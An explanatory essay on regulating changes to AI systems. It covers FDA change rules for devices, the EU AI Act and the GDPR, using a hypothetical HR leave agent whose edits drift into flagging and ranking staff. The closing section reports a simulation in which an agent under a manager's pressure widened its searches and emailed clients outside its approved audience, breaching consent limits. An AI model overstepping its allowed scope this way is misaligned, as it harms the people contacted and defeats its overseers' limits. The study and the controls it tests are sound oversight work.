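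When a manufacturer files a new 510(k) for a change, it should also describe earlier changes that needed no submission, if they affect details a 510(k) normally contains. For example, the filing should include a reworded safety warning but not a different resistor on a circuit board. FDA's reviewer can then see how much the device has changed since its last clearance. During the review, the manufacturer can still release changes that need no submission, as long as they work independently of the one under review.

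Applying FDA's rule to the leave agent would mean comparing edit 6 with the approved agent, which only answered questions about leave, rather than with the version from edit 5, which already flagged employees.

### When the use changes

FDA refers manufacturers to the companion guidance to decide whether a device has acquired a new purpose, because the software questions do not settle this. The guidance distinguishes intended use from indications for use. Intended use is the general purpose of a device or its function. It includes the indications for use, which describe the disease or condition the device addresses and the patients it is for.

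A change that describes a new disease, condition or patient population will probably need a new 510(k). FDA tells manufacturers to judge whether a population is new by comparing the old and new patients' demographics, diagnosis, prognosis, other illnesses and potential for complications. A difference in any of these would likely mean filing. For instance, a device cleared for people with stage IV cancer may carry new risks for people at stage III, and the manufacturer should assess those risks before extending the device to them. But a company with three cleared indications that decides to market only two would probably not have to file.

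A small edit to a device's directions can be enough to require a new review. In one example, a manufacturer changes the directions from using the device when symptoms occur to using it "once per day". The device stays the same, and the formal statement of indications may too. But FDA would expect a new submission, because the new directions turn a treatment for sick people into a preventive measure for healthy ones.

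The companion guidance also covers changes in who uses a device, where and how often. Moving equipment from an operating theatre to a hospital recovery room may make little difference, because professionals supervise its use in both. Moving it into patients' homes is more likely to need review, as is selling a prescription device over the counter. A switch from periodic to continuous monitoring requires a risk assessment. An agent that starts sending its summaries every week, as the leave agent did at edit 4, has changed in a similar way.

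The FDA considers a change from a general use to a more specific one among the hardest to assess. The specific use may seem to fall within the general one but still introduce risks that nobody considered. This could be a common problem with agents, because an approval to "support HR" would cover both looking up a holiday and drafting a dismissal letter.

The method is limited because it begins when the manufacturer changes something, and a hospital can start using a device in a new way without telling anyone. FDA advises manufacturers to monitor how people use their devices and to update warnings promptly, and it may look beyond the label for evidence that the intended use has changed. Even so, the flowcharts would not have helped much with a case like TraceTogether.

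### Writing down a "no"

A manufacturer that decides not to file must show how it reached that decision. FDA says that highlighting a path through the flowchart, or answering each question with only "yes" or "no", is not enough. The record should describe the change and the reason for it, compare the modified device with the most recently cleared version, and explain the answers to the relevant questions. Someone signs the record, and an FDA investigator or another outsider should be able to follow its reasoning without help.

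Manufacturers may write procedures that set different levels of detail for documenting different kinds of change. A new company name on a label, for example, needs only a short entry. This flexibility matters for an agent's owner too, because a team that has to write several pages about every corrected typo will soon stop keeping the record.

The legal basis for these records has changed since 2017. Both guidance documents refer to the Quality System regulation, which required manufacturers to review, approve and document design changes. On 2 February 2026 the Quality Management System Regulation replaced it, withdrawing most of the old text and adopting an international standard, ISO 13485:2016, by reference. Provisions cited by section number in the 2017 documents may therefore no longer exist. FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar when taken as a whole, and the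 companion guidance has a note at the front advising manufacturers to check the current rules. The test for when to file a new 510(k) comes from a separate regulation, so the questions and the fixed baseline still apply.

### Approving changes in advance

Manufacturers retrain AI models on new data, and under the ordinary rules each significant retraining could require another 510(k) submission. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes its planned changes when it first applies, FDA reviews them along with the device, and the manufacturer can later make those changes without applying again. The law covers every type of device, as FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) explains, although FDA wrote its detailed advice for devices that use AI.

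FDA issued the current edition of that advice, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. A plan has to describe the changes, set out the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The previous edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends that a plan include a limited number of specific changes, each with its own test and a pass mark set beforehand. The method should also cover where new data will come from, how the manufacturer will tell users about an update, and how it will monitor the device afterwards. One of the edition's questions for manufacturers is whether they can return devices to an earlier version if an update goes badly.

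A plan cannot take a device outside its intended use, and it generally should not change the indications either. The 2024 edition illustrates this limit with software that monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. The example plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's. Here too the baseline is fixed, so small losses of sensitivity cannot add up beyond that margin over successive retrainings.

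In one scenario, the manufacturer retrains the model, meets the target and releases the update. In another, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate as before, but the manufacturer notices that it can now predict instability before it begins. To add prediction to the device's indications, the company needs a new submission, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. The new use was an unintended by-product of an approved improvement, and the model would have passed every test designed for the old use.

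Changing who uses the software has the same effect. Another plan allows software that analyses skin lesions to run on more smartphones, as long as their cameras meet a minimum standard. It does not allow the manufacturer to offer the software directly to patients and have it advise them to see a dermatologist. The analysis would be much the same, but patients would receive the result without a primary care professional involved.

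Manufacturers must follow the methods in their approved plan as well as its list of changes. In one example, a ventilator maker's plan included the change, but the company had to test it against a different reference standard from the one it had promised, so it needs a new submission. Departing from a plan can make a device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize devices or seek a court order. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a summary by two lawyers, confirms that the August 2025 edition of the guidance keeps these limits and that most changes to a plan itself also require a new submission.

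Such plans are spreading beyond AI and the United States. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* included a final guidance on them for medical devices generally. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for adopting them. How to regulate generative AI, the kind of model behind most office agents, is less settled. FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper in August asking for views on how to assess the risks of devices that use it, evaluate them before release and monitor them afterwards.

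### The European flowcharts

The EU has comparable flowcharts in MDCG 2020-3 Rev.1, guidance from a group of national device authorities, but they serve a narrower purpose. Devices certified under the EU's old device directives can stay on sale for a transitional period after the Medical Device Regulation replaced those directives. If a manufacturer makes a significant change to such a device's design or intended purpose, the device loses this exemption and must be certified under the new regulation. The flowcharts help the manufacturer decide whether a change is significant. The EU AI Act has a separate test for "substantial modification".

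The EU and FDA agree on many points. In the EU, correcting a software error, closing a security hole or restricting a device to fewer uses is normally not a significant change. The two differ on automation. The EU's software chart counts a change as significant when an algorithm that acts on its own output replaces input from a user. FDA would often reach the same conclusion, as it did with the specimen check, but only after the manufacturer had worked out what harm the human step prevented. The EU rule is cruder but easier to apply, because someone with no training in risk analysis can tell whether software now does something a person used to do.

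### Self-assessment and chains of comparison

The manufacturer answers all of FDA's questions about its own product. If it decides that a change needs no 510(k), it can start selling the new version immediately, and FDA may not see the reasoning unless an investigator asks for the file or the company makes a later submission. A company facing a deadline therefore has a reason to decide that no 510(k) is needed. The written record and the threat of enforcement discourage wrong decisions, but it is hard to know how often manufacturers make them because the records are kept in private files.

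The baseline also moves. Whenever FDA clears a new 510(k), the manufacturer measures later changes against the device it describes. New products can drift even further. Device B can reach the market because it resembles device A, and device C because it resembles B, even though nobody has compared C with A.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one such chain for the ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves against a metal socket. Its maker, DePuy, recalled it in 2010. Its line of predicates went back more than five decades and included 95 devices, among them older metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because too many patients needed a second operation. The case shows that a comparison at every step can still link a device to very distant ancestors, and that an ancestor's failure does not automatically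 disqualify its descendants. One implant cannot show how often chains go wrong, and a long chain is not dangerous in itself.

Congress guarded against part of this problem when it created change control plans. A manufacturer that uses a device with such a plan as its predicate must compare its own product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, a competitor could start from a device that had already been changed as far as another company's plan allowed. But FDA notes that once it has cleared a later submission that includes those changes, the updated device can also serve as a predicate.

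Organisations can create similar chains when they approve AI agents. A company might approve an absence agent because it resembles the leave agent, and then a performance agent because it resembles the absence agent. Each approval may look reasonable, even though nobody has assessed the last agent's job from scratch.

### What carries over to an office agent

An organisation can adopt the central habit without a regulator by comparing each new version with the last one it approved and writing down why each change does or doesn't matter. Advance approval would also transfer well. A company could let the leave agent's owner load the new leave policy every January, provided the agent still answers a fixed set of test questions correctly and gains no new users or data. This would save the owner time on routine updates and let reviewers spend theirs on other changes.

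FDA's method is harder to apply to office agents because it relies on things that a device manufacturer already has, such as a detailed description of the cleared product. An office agent may have nothing comparable beyond an email approving it. If nobody wrote down the approved design, the agent's owner cannot tell whether an edit restores that design, and any comparison with the baseline depends on what people remember.

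Device law also makes one company responsible for the whole product, including the parts it buys. If the supplier of an oxygen sensor issues a new version, the maker of the monitor that contains it has to assess the resulting change to the monitor's software. FDA also expects the maker to know which versions of outside software the monitor includes. With an agent, the model may come from one company and the surrounding software from another, while an HR team writes the instructions and a senior manager sets the targets. Each can change what the agent does to people. Unless the organisation names someone to assess the combined result, each can reasonably assume that somebody else is doing it.

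FDA's definition of serious harm is the part of its approach that suits offices least. An undeserved disciplinary warning rarely causes an injury that needs medical treatment, so under that definition all eight edits to the leave agent would pass the questions about serious harm, even the removal of HR's sign-off. The organisation needs a different test, and the natural candidate is whether an edit could lead the agent to contribute to a consequential decision.

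## What the law counts as a change of purpose

In place of FDA's definition of serious harm, an organisation could use the list of consequential decisions in Annex III of the EU's AI Act. The list names uses of AI in eight areas, including employment, education, public benefits, credit and policing. A system intended for one of those uses normally counts as high-risk. Its provider is usually the company that develops it and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider must manage the system's risks, check its data, document how it works, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets these requirements. In employment and most other Annex III areas, providers carry out this check themselves. An organisation that only uses the system is a deployer and has fewer duties.

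The company approved the leave agent to explain the leave policy, a use that is not on the list. A later edit to the agent may give it a use that is on the list, and someone then has to take on the provider's duties.

### Two rules about change

The Act has one rule for changing a system that is already high-risk and another for turning an ordinary system into a high-risk one.

For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act regulates "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which it was assessed. Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment. If a deployer made the change, Article 25(1)(b) treats the deployer as the provider. Changes to a system that keeps learning after release are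 exempt if the provider set their limits in advance and documented them. The FDA's change control plans work similarly.

In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department later uses the system to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Schnurr thinks this is probably a substantial modification, because it adds another Annex III use along with data and functions that nobody assessed.

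He finds smaller changes harder to judge. The retailer might extend the ranking to every job it advertises, retrain the model on the past year's applications, or lower the score needed to make the shortlist. The supplier might replace the underlying language model. Any of these could change who gets an interview. Whether a change counts as substantial depends partly on how broadly the provider drew the first assessment. The more changes the provider anticipated, the fewer will trigger a new assessment.

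Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who makes an AI system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes its provider, even if the software stays the same. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company builds a recruiting tool that sends a general-purpose assistant a job description and a batch of CVs and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company is now the provider of a high-risk recruitment system, although the assistant works as it did before.

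A system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats a system as high-risk from the start if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses. Excluding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's own examples promote them. Responsibility for an HR agent could therefore rest with the provider or with the customer who changed its purpose, depending on how the provider described the product.

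When a customer becomes the provider, the original supplier stops being the provider of that system but has to help. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, this help includes handing over technical documentation, explaining known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. The supplier owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An HR team that overlooks such a condition could end up with all of a provider's duties and no right to the supplier's help.

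### The exemption for preparatory tasks

Some systems used in Annex III areas do only minor work. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system from high-risk status if it is meant for one of four kinds of task:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories;
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
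- preparing for an assessment, for instance by indexing or searching files.

None of these exemptions applies if the system profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, behaviour or performance at work. Providers judge for themselves whether an exemption applies, but they must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database before putting it into service.

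The European Commission reads the exemptions narrowly. Giving a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions may count as preparatory work, but recommending what to do about a particular claimant does not, even though the officer makes the final decision. Scoring or ranking the material that a decision depends on also goes beyond a narrow procedural task.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, keeping a person in the process does not remove high-risk status, because classification depends on what the system is for. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status. A person's role can help show that the system's task is only preparatory, but a provider cannot gain an exemption just by requiring someone to approve the output. In employment, the Commission also treats a decision as covered if a manager formally makes it but relies significantly on the system. An argument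 like UnitedHealth's, that physicians sign every denial, would not by itself change a system's classification.

A company also cannot avoid the rules by dividing the work, for example by giving the absence flags to one agent and the warning letters to another. The Commission treats connected systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about someone, and it mentions agents specifically.

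### Dates and missing guidance

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus (Regulation 2026/1744), which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act will apply to a high-risk system already in service on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. According to a recital in the original Act, "significant change" means much the same as "substantial modification".

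If a private employer made all eight edits to the leave agent by November 2027, it might have no obligations under the high-risk rules until it next made a significant change. In effect, the version in use on 2 December 2027 would become the legal baseline, however far it had already drifted.

The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the original deadline of 2 February (IAPP, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). It took comments until 23 July and plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026 (Secure Privacy, *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*). The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably use it as a starting point.

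Guidance on changes to a system is further behind. The Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification and on Article 25. In the May draft, the Commission said it was still preparing the Article 25 guidelines, and in June Schnurr described guidance on both subjects as forthcoming. The May draft can help an employer decide whether a leave agent is high-risk today, but it offers little on how much an edit may change an agent that is already high-risk.

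### Where the leave agent enters Annex III

Point 4(b) of Annex III covers AI intended for managing people at work, including systems for making decisions that affect the terms of someone's employment and systems for monitoring and evaluating their performance or behaviour. The European Commission counts leave rights among the terms of employment and cites refusing a leave request as an example of a covered decision. If the owner had let the agent refuse leave requests, that edit alone would probably have made it high-risk.

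Edits 1 and 2 are fairly safe, because the agent doesn't yet monitor anyone.

Edits 3 and 4, which give managers summaries of their staff's absences, resemble one of the Commission's examples. In that example, a manufacturer's system collects attendance records from a timekeeping application every month and sends managers a report on a fixed date. The Commission places this system within point 4(b) but exempts it as preparatory, because it only organises information that employees entered themselves. The system gives no scores, makes no recommendations and flags nobody. The leave agent could qualify for the same exemption if its summaries contain only dates and totals. But a language model asked for a summary may well add that someone is "often away on Thursdays", which is close to an evaluation.

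The agent arguably becomes high-risk at edit 5, when it starts flagging unusual absences. Unlike the manufacturer's system, it now judges an employee's behaviour and reports that judgement to her manager. This is probably also profiling, which rules out every exemption. The agent decides for itself what counts as unusual, which weakens any objection that a flag need not be a judgement. The objection would be stronger if the owner had told the agent to mark anyone absent for more than ten days. It would then only be applying a fixed rule, and the Commission accepts that simple classification is not always profiling. Even then, the manufacturer's exemption is based on a system that flags no one. At edit 6 the agent starts ranking employees, which removes most of the remaining doubt. The output first appears on an official form at edit 7, so a reviewer who waited for that would be two edits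 late.

If the company built the agent itself from a supplier's model, it is probably already the provider, and would have had to document and register its exemption when edit 3 brought the agent within point 4(b). If it instead configured a supplier's finished leave agent, Article 25(1)(c) would make it the provider at edit 5. In either case, it would have to tell the affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, so the employee with hospital treatment every second Thursday would learn that the agent was looking for patterns in her absences.

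The rule on substantial modification applies from edit 5 onwards. Edit 7, which has the agent fill in warning forms, extends its purpose but stays within point 4(b). Schnurr finds the Act unclear about how far a purpose can expand within a single listed use. Edit 8, which drops HR's sign-off, doesn't change the agent's classification, but it could breach the requirement for human oversight, and a change that affects compliance can be a substantial modification. All of this assumes that somebody noticed edit 5, because otherwise the company has no conformity assessment to compare edits 7 and 8 with.

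### Assistants that nobody assessed for a purpose

Many companies give every employee a general-purpose assistant instead of setting up a leave agent, and people find their own uses for it. Schnurr argues that the rules on change work poorly here because they compare a modified system with an assessed one, and a general-purpose assistant has no assessed baseline.

Schnurr gives the example of HR staff who still screen and rank job applicants by hand but use an assistant to summarise CVs. Some also ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. Nobody has decided to introduce a recruitment system, and it is unclear whether these habits count as changing the assistant's purpose. He raises the same question about university teachers who use an assistant to write sample answers and then mark students' work against them. If uses like these count, a great many deployers would become providers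 of high-risk systems. Schnurr thinks that would be disproportionate, since suppliers design these assistants for all kinds of work.

If a supplier turns the assistant into an agent that can plan and use other software, it might carry out a task on the Annex III list as a step towards some broader goal, although no one at the company chose that use. Article 25(1)(c) depends on someone having modified the purpose. When the purpose emerges from the agent's own behaviour, it is hard to say whether the supplier or the company modified it. Schnurr asks the Commission for guidance on this and does not propose an answer.

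CERRE, the Brussels think tank that published Schnurr's paper, has regulators, universities and companies among its members. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that gave support or input to the series it appeared in, though CERRE states that they are not responsible for its contents. Microsoft sells workplace assistants, and its customers would be more cautious about buying them if ordinary use could turn an HR department into a provider. The problem Schnurr describes is real, but a higher threshold could miss uses that affect job applicants. A comparison table can influence who gets an interview whether or not the employer bought the assistant for recruitment. Setting the right threshold would require evidence of how much such summaries affect decisions, which the paper does not offer.

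Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the rules, but suggests that regulators could require a periodic check on whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. The FDA does something similar by comparing each version with the last one it cleared. The Act already provides some basis for such a check, because its definition of substantial modification refers to the initial conformity assessment, not the previous version. Schnurr adds that regulators should weigh the check against the extra work it would create for companies.

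### Behaviour that drifts at run time

An agent can also change without its owner editing it. It may store memories of earlier conversations, or alter its approach after a plan fails, and so handle the same request differently six months after approval. In *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), Nannini, Smith and colleagues ask when such a change goes beyond what the provider anticipated and becomes a substantial modification. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements.

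This is a stronger claim than Schnurr's, though the two are compatible. Schnurr mostly considers who becomes responsible when an ordinary assistant begins doing high-risk work, whereas Nannini and colleagues consider agents that are already high-risk, where the provider is known but may be unable to show that the system still complies. Their conclusion depends heavily on the word "untraceable", so at least in principle it would not apply to a provider whose logs record what changed and when. Owner edits should be easier to trace than learned behaviour because a person makes each one deliberately, but only if somebody records them.

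Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin with an inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. This is good advice for most of the eight edits, since the inventory would change when the leave agent gained access to HR records, began reporting to managers, started sending weekly messages and filled in its first warning form.

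At edit 5, however, the inventory might not change at all. The agent would still use the same records to send the same managers a weekly message about the same employees, but the message would now identify some of those employees as unusual. To catch the edit that arguably makes the agent high-risk, the inventory would also have to describe what kind of statement the agent makes about people.

### Data protection rules that already apply

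The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, so an employer cannot put off the question of purpose until December 2027. An organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not go on to use it in a way that is incompatible with them. If neither the person's consent nor a specific law covers a new use, Article 6(4) tells the organisation to judge compatibility by considering, among other things:

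- any link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned;
- the nature of the data, particularly whether it includes sensitive information such as health data;
- the possible consequences for those people;
- safeguards such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

Telling an employee her own leave balance, as the agent does after edit 1, passes this test easily. Edit 5 is much more doubtful. Flagging unusual absences is linked to keeping leave records, but employees have little choice about giving their employer this information. Sick leave reveals something about a person's health, and a flag could lead to a warning. Replacing names with codes would make the flag useless, because the manager needs to know who it is about.

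The employer might answer that it had always kept absence records partly to manage attendance, in which case edit 5 introduces no new purpose. Whether that is true depends largely on what it told staff when it collected the data. If the purpose is new, the employer must tell staff before it starts using the records that way.

Under the AI Act, a change of purpose is judged against the system's intended purpose, while under the GDPR it is judged against the purpose for which the organisation first collected the data, perhaps years before the agent existed. An edit can therefore fall within an agent's approved purpose and still lead to unlawful use of the records the agent reads.

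The GDPR also requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. Under Article 35(11), the organisation must, where necessary, review whether its processing still matches that assessment, "at least when there is a change of the risk". This duty doesn't depend on showing that the purpose has changed or that the new use is on a list. Edit 8 would justify a review because removing the HR officer makes a mistaken warning more likely. The article sets no deadline in days. It also applies only if there was an earlier assessment, which the company may not have carried out for an agent that only explained the leave policy. In that case, the company would have to check at each edit whether the agent now needs a first assessment.

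### Reassessment rules in North America

North American rules vary more in whom they cover and in whether they set a deadline.

For US federal agencies, the main document is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments and covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Neither document applies to private employers.

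California's privacy regulations, in force since January 2026, apply to private companies above certain size or data-handling thresholds. They require a risk assessment for several kinds of data use, including the use of automated technology to make significant decisions about people.

In 2024, Colorado passed a law that would have required deployers of high-risk AI to complete an impact assessment every year and after each major modification. Lawmakers postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026, before those duties had begun. The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the impact assessments and relies on notices, explanations of adverse decisions and human review.

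| Rule | Change that requires reassessment | How soon | Who must do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | No single trigger; agencies monitor for changes in the system, its data or its context of use, and update their impact assessments periodically | No fixed number of days; agencies set their own schedules | The agency using the AI |
| California privacy regulations | A material change, meaning one that creates or increases harm to people or weakens a safeguard; a new purpose may qualify | As soon as feasible and within 45 days of the change; otherwise at least every three years | The business |
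| Colorado SB 26-189 | No impact assessment after a change; the 2024 law would have required one after an "intentional and substantial modification" | No deadline; the 2024 law would have allowed 90 days | Nobody; under the 2024 law, the deployer |
| Canadian Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A change in the system's functionality or scope | No fixed number of days; departments also review on a schedule | The senior official responsible for the programme |

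California has the clearest deadline, which is 45 days after the change. A company must finish its first assessment before it starts using the data, but it can run a changed agent for six weeks before updating that assessment. The leave agent sends summaries weekly, so managers could receive six rounds of flags in that time.

California also gives human involvement much more weight than the European Commission does. Its rules on automated decisions apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person's involvement counts if they know how to interpret the output, consider it alongside other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. An HR officer who investigates each warning would meet that standard, but a manager who submits whatever the agent has filled in might not. Edit 8 can therefore affect whether California's rules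 apply, although it doesn't affect classification in the EU.

Even then, the leave agent might fall outside those rules. California's list of significant employment decisions includes hiring, pay, promotion, demotion, suspension and dismissal, but a first warning is not obviously any of these. The company might still need a risk assessment because absence records can contain sensitive health information.

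## Recording an agent's approved purpose and every later edit

Applying the AI Act, the GDPR or California's regulations involves comparing what a system does now with what somebody assessed or announced earlier. If the only record of the leave agent's approval is an email agreeing to "the leave bot", nobody can make that comparison. The company needs a purpose statement recording what it approved the agent to do, and an edit log recording every change since.

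### The purpose statement

A purpose statement needs six fields: the agent's users, its data, whom or what its output is about, the kind of output, what happens to the output, and the human step before the output takes effect. It should also list excluded uses and name the approver. The approver should come from outside the team that owns the agent, so that the team cannot approve its own edits.

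A technical specification would probably omit how the output is used and what a person must do before it is used, although nH Predict reportedly drifted in these areas.

For the leave agent as it stood before the first edit, the statement could look like this:

| Field | Approved purpose of the leave agent |
|---|---|
| Users | Any employee, asking on their own behalf |
| Data | The current leave policy and the calendar of public holidays; no records about individuals |
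| Whom or what the output is about | The company's leave rules |
| Kind of output | An explanation in answer to a question; no scores, flags, rankings or recommendations about people |
| What happens to the output | It appears on the screen of the employee who asked and goes nowhere else |
| Human step before it takes effect | None, because an explanation changes nobody's leave, pay or record; employees still request leave through HR |
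| Excluded uses | Monitoring attendance; comparing or assessing employees; deciding leave requests; contributing to any decision on discipline, pay, promotion or dismissal |
| Approver | The head of compliance, by name, with the date |

Most of the eight edits conflict with a line of this statement. Edit 1 gives the agent records about individuals. Edit 2 lets managers ask on behalf of their teams. At edit 3 the output is about someone other than the person asking, and at edit 4 it goes out without anyone asking. Edits 5 and 6 replace explanations with flags and then a ranking, both of which the statement excludes. Edit 7 puts the output on a disciplinary form.

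An edit that conflicts with the statement may still be a good idea. Telling employees how many days they have left is useful, and the approver would probably accept edit 1 and amend the statement, but only after somebody outside the HR team had looked at it.

Reviewers can detect edit 5 by checking the field for the kind of output, whereas an inventory of tools and data could miss it. Edit 8 is harder to detect because the original statement requires no human step, and dropping HR's sign-off therefore doesn't contradict it. If the company had approved edit 7 and added the sign-off to the statement, edit 8 would clearly have conflicted with it. The approver should therefore update the statement whenever the organisation approves a change, and nobody else should amend it. If the owner rewrites the statement after every edit, the agent will always match it, and comparing the two won't show any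 drift.

### How narrow to make the wording

If the company had approved the agent to "support HR with leave and absence", all eight edits would have fit within that purpose. Owners are tempted to use broad wording because it lets them make harmless improvements without asking permission. The AI Act's exemption for changes planned in advance gives providers another reason to prefer broad wording.

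A purpose statement can also be too narrow. If it covers only "questions in English about version 3 of the leave policy", the agent departs from its purpose whenever HR revises the policy or an employee writes in French. The approver would get many trivial requests to change the statement and would probably start accepting them without much thought. The approver could then accept a request to let the agent rank employees just as carelessly.

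The wording of an approved purpose can be loose about subjects, languages and document versions, which rarely affect whether anyone is harmed, and strict about personal data, judgements of people, where the output goes and who checks it. For example, if the company widened the leave agent's data to "published staff policies", the agent could answer questions about parking permits without a new approval but still could not read anyone's absence record.

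A drafter can test the wording before the approver signs it by listing a dozen edits the owner might want over the next year, some harmless and some worrying, and checking which ones the statement would allow. If it would allow a ranking of employees or forbid correcting a holiday date, it needs another draft.

Listing excluded uses gives some protection when the rest of the purpose statement is broad. For a general-purpose assistant, which has no assessed baseline, exclusions may be most of what an organisation can usefully write. But they cover only what the drafter thought of, and an owner can describe the same activity in other words. An exclusion for "monitoring attendance" might not seem to apply to a weekly summary that helps managers plan staff cover. An exclusion is harder to get round if it describes the effect on people, such as "contributing to any decision on discipline".

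### Telling the agent its purpose

The company can also copy the purpose statement into the agent's instructions. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) tested how much difference this makes when a manager wants the agent to do more.

The simulation was set at a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff and a database of 415 invented contacts. The agent had to email quarterly performance updates to existing clients who counted as professional investors and had consented to direct marketing. Only 14 people met all three conditions in the version of the database used for the main comparison. In Hong Kong, using personal data for direct marketing without consent is punishable by up to three years in prison. The agent could search the contacts, look up portfolios, read documents and send emails, which were logged but not delivered.

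Voroshilov gave the agent one of two sets of instructions. The first stated the task and its three conditions in a single sentence. The second was vague and described the agent only as helping the team "with client communications and quarterly reporting". He thinks small firms often set up agents with vague instructions like these, while a compliance officer knows the conditions but they aren't written anywhere the agent can read them.

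In the hardest test, whenever the agent reported that it had finished, a simulated manager complained that it had reached too few people. The manager sent up to six of these messages, including "I need a serious number by end of day". None of them named an ineligible group or gave permission to drop a condition. If the agent asked whom to include, the manager told it to use its judgement.

| Agent's instructions | Pressure from the manager | Runs | Runs that widened the search | Runs that emailed people outside the approved audience |
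|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose stated | None | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Purpose stated | One request to contact people the firm had lost touch with | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Purpose stated | Two requests for livelier emails | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Purpose stated | Three messages asking for more recipients | 15 | 15 | 2 |
| Purpose stated | Six messages asking for more recipients | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Purpose vague | Six messages asking for more recipients | 15 | 15 | 13 |

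When six messages pressured the agent, it breached its limits in 4 of 15 runs if its purpose was stated and in 13 of 15 if its purpose was vague. If the wording made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in only about one experiment in 400. These counts exclude mistakes caused by the firm's own records. Even without pressure, the agent emailed between one and five people in each run whose duplicate entries contradicted each other, so the firm could not have shown they were eligible.

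The paper's abstract makes the gap look wider by comparing two breaches in fifteen runs of the milder three-message test with thirteen in the six-message test. The abstract also describes 94% of the 220 people emailed in the worst run as lacking demonstrable consent. The detailed results show that 94% were ineligible for some reason, including 131 people (60% of the total) who lacked consent.

All 30 runs with six messages included at least one search that dropped a condition. Stating the purpose did not stop the agent from looking at people it should not have contacted, but it usually stopped the agent from emailing them. Voroshilov counts a breach only when the agent sent something, and leaves open whether compiling the list was already an unlawful use of the data. An organisation with a purpose statement can be stricter, because a search outside the approved data or people departs from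 that statement whether or not the agent then sends anything.

The emails were accurate and well written, but they went to the wrong people. A compliance officer reading them one at a time would have found nothing wrong. To catch the error, she would have needed to compare the list of recipients with a written description of the approved audience.

The agent dropped different conditions in different versions of the database. In the main version, ignoring investor status raised the number of candidates from 14 to 94, and the agent did so while still respecting consent. In another version, with worse consent records, ignoring investor status raised the number only from 8 to 19, and the agent ignored consent in all 15 runs. Voroshilov concludes that the agent drops whichever condition excludes the most contacts. His figures do not quite fit this, since ignoring consent in the main database would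 have yielded 140 candidates, more than the 94 from ignoring investor status. The agent seems to have given consent some weight until ignoring investor status added very few candidates. The rule an agent breaks may therefore depend on the records it works with, so a supplier's tests on other data are a poor guide.

Voroshilov then added four controls to the vague version. The system repeated the approved purpose at every turn, restricted searches to the approved audience, logged what the agent was authorised to do and what it did, and checked each email against the purpose before sending it. With all four controls, none of the 15 runs widened its search or emailed anyone ineligible, and 13 reached all 14 eligible clients. Without the restriction on searches, 11 of 15 runs widened their searches, but none tried to email the extra people. With only the log and the final check, every run widened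 its search and made between two and twelve attempts to email ineligible people. The check blocked every attempt, but these runs took about twice as many steps, and two emailed nobody.

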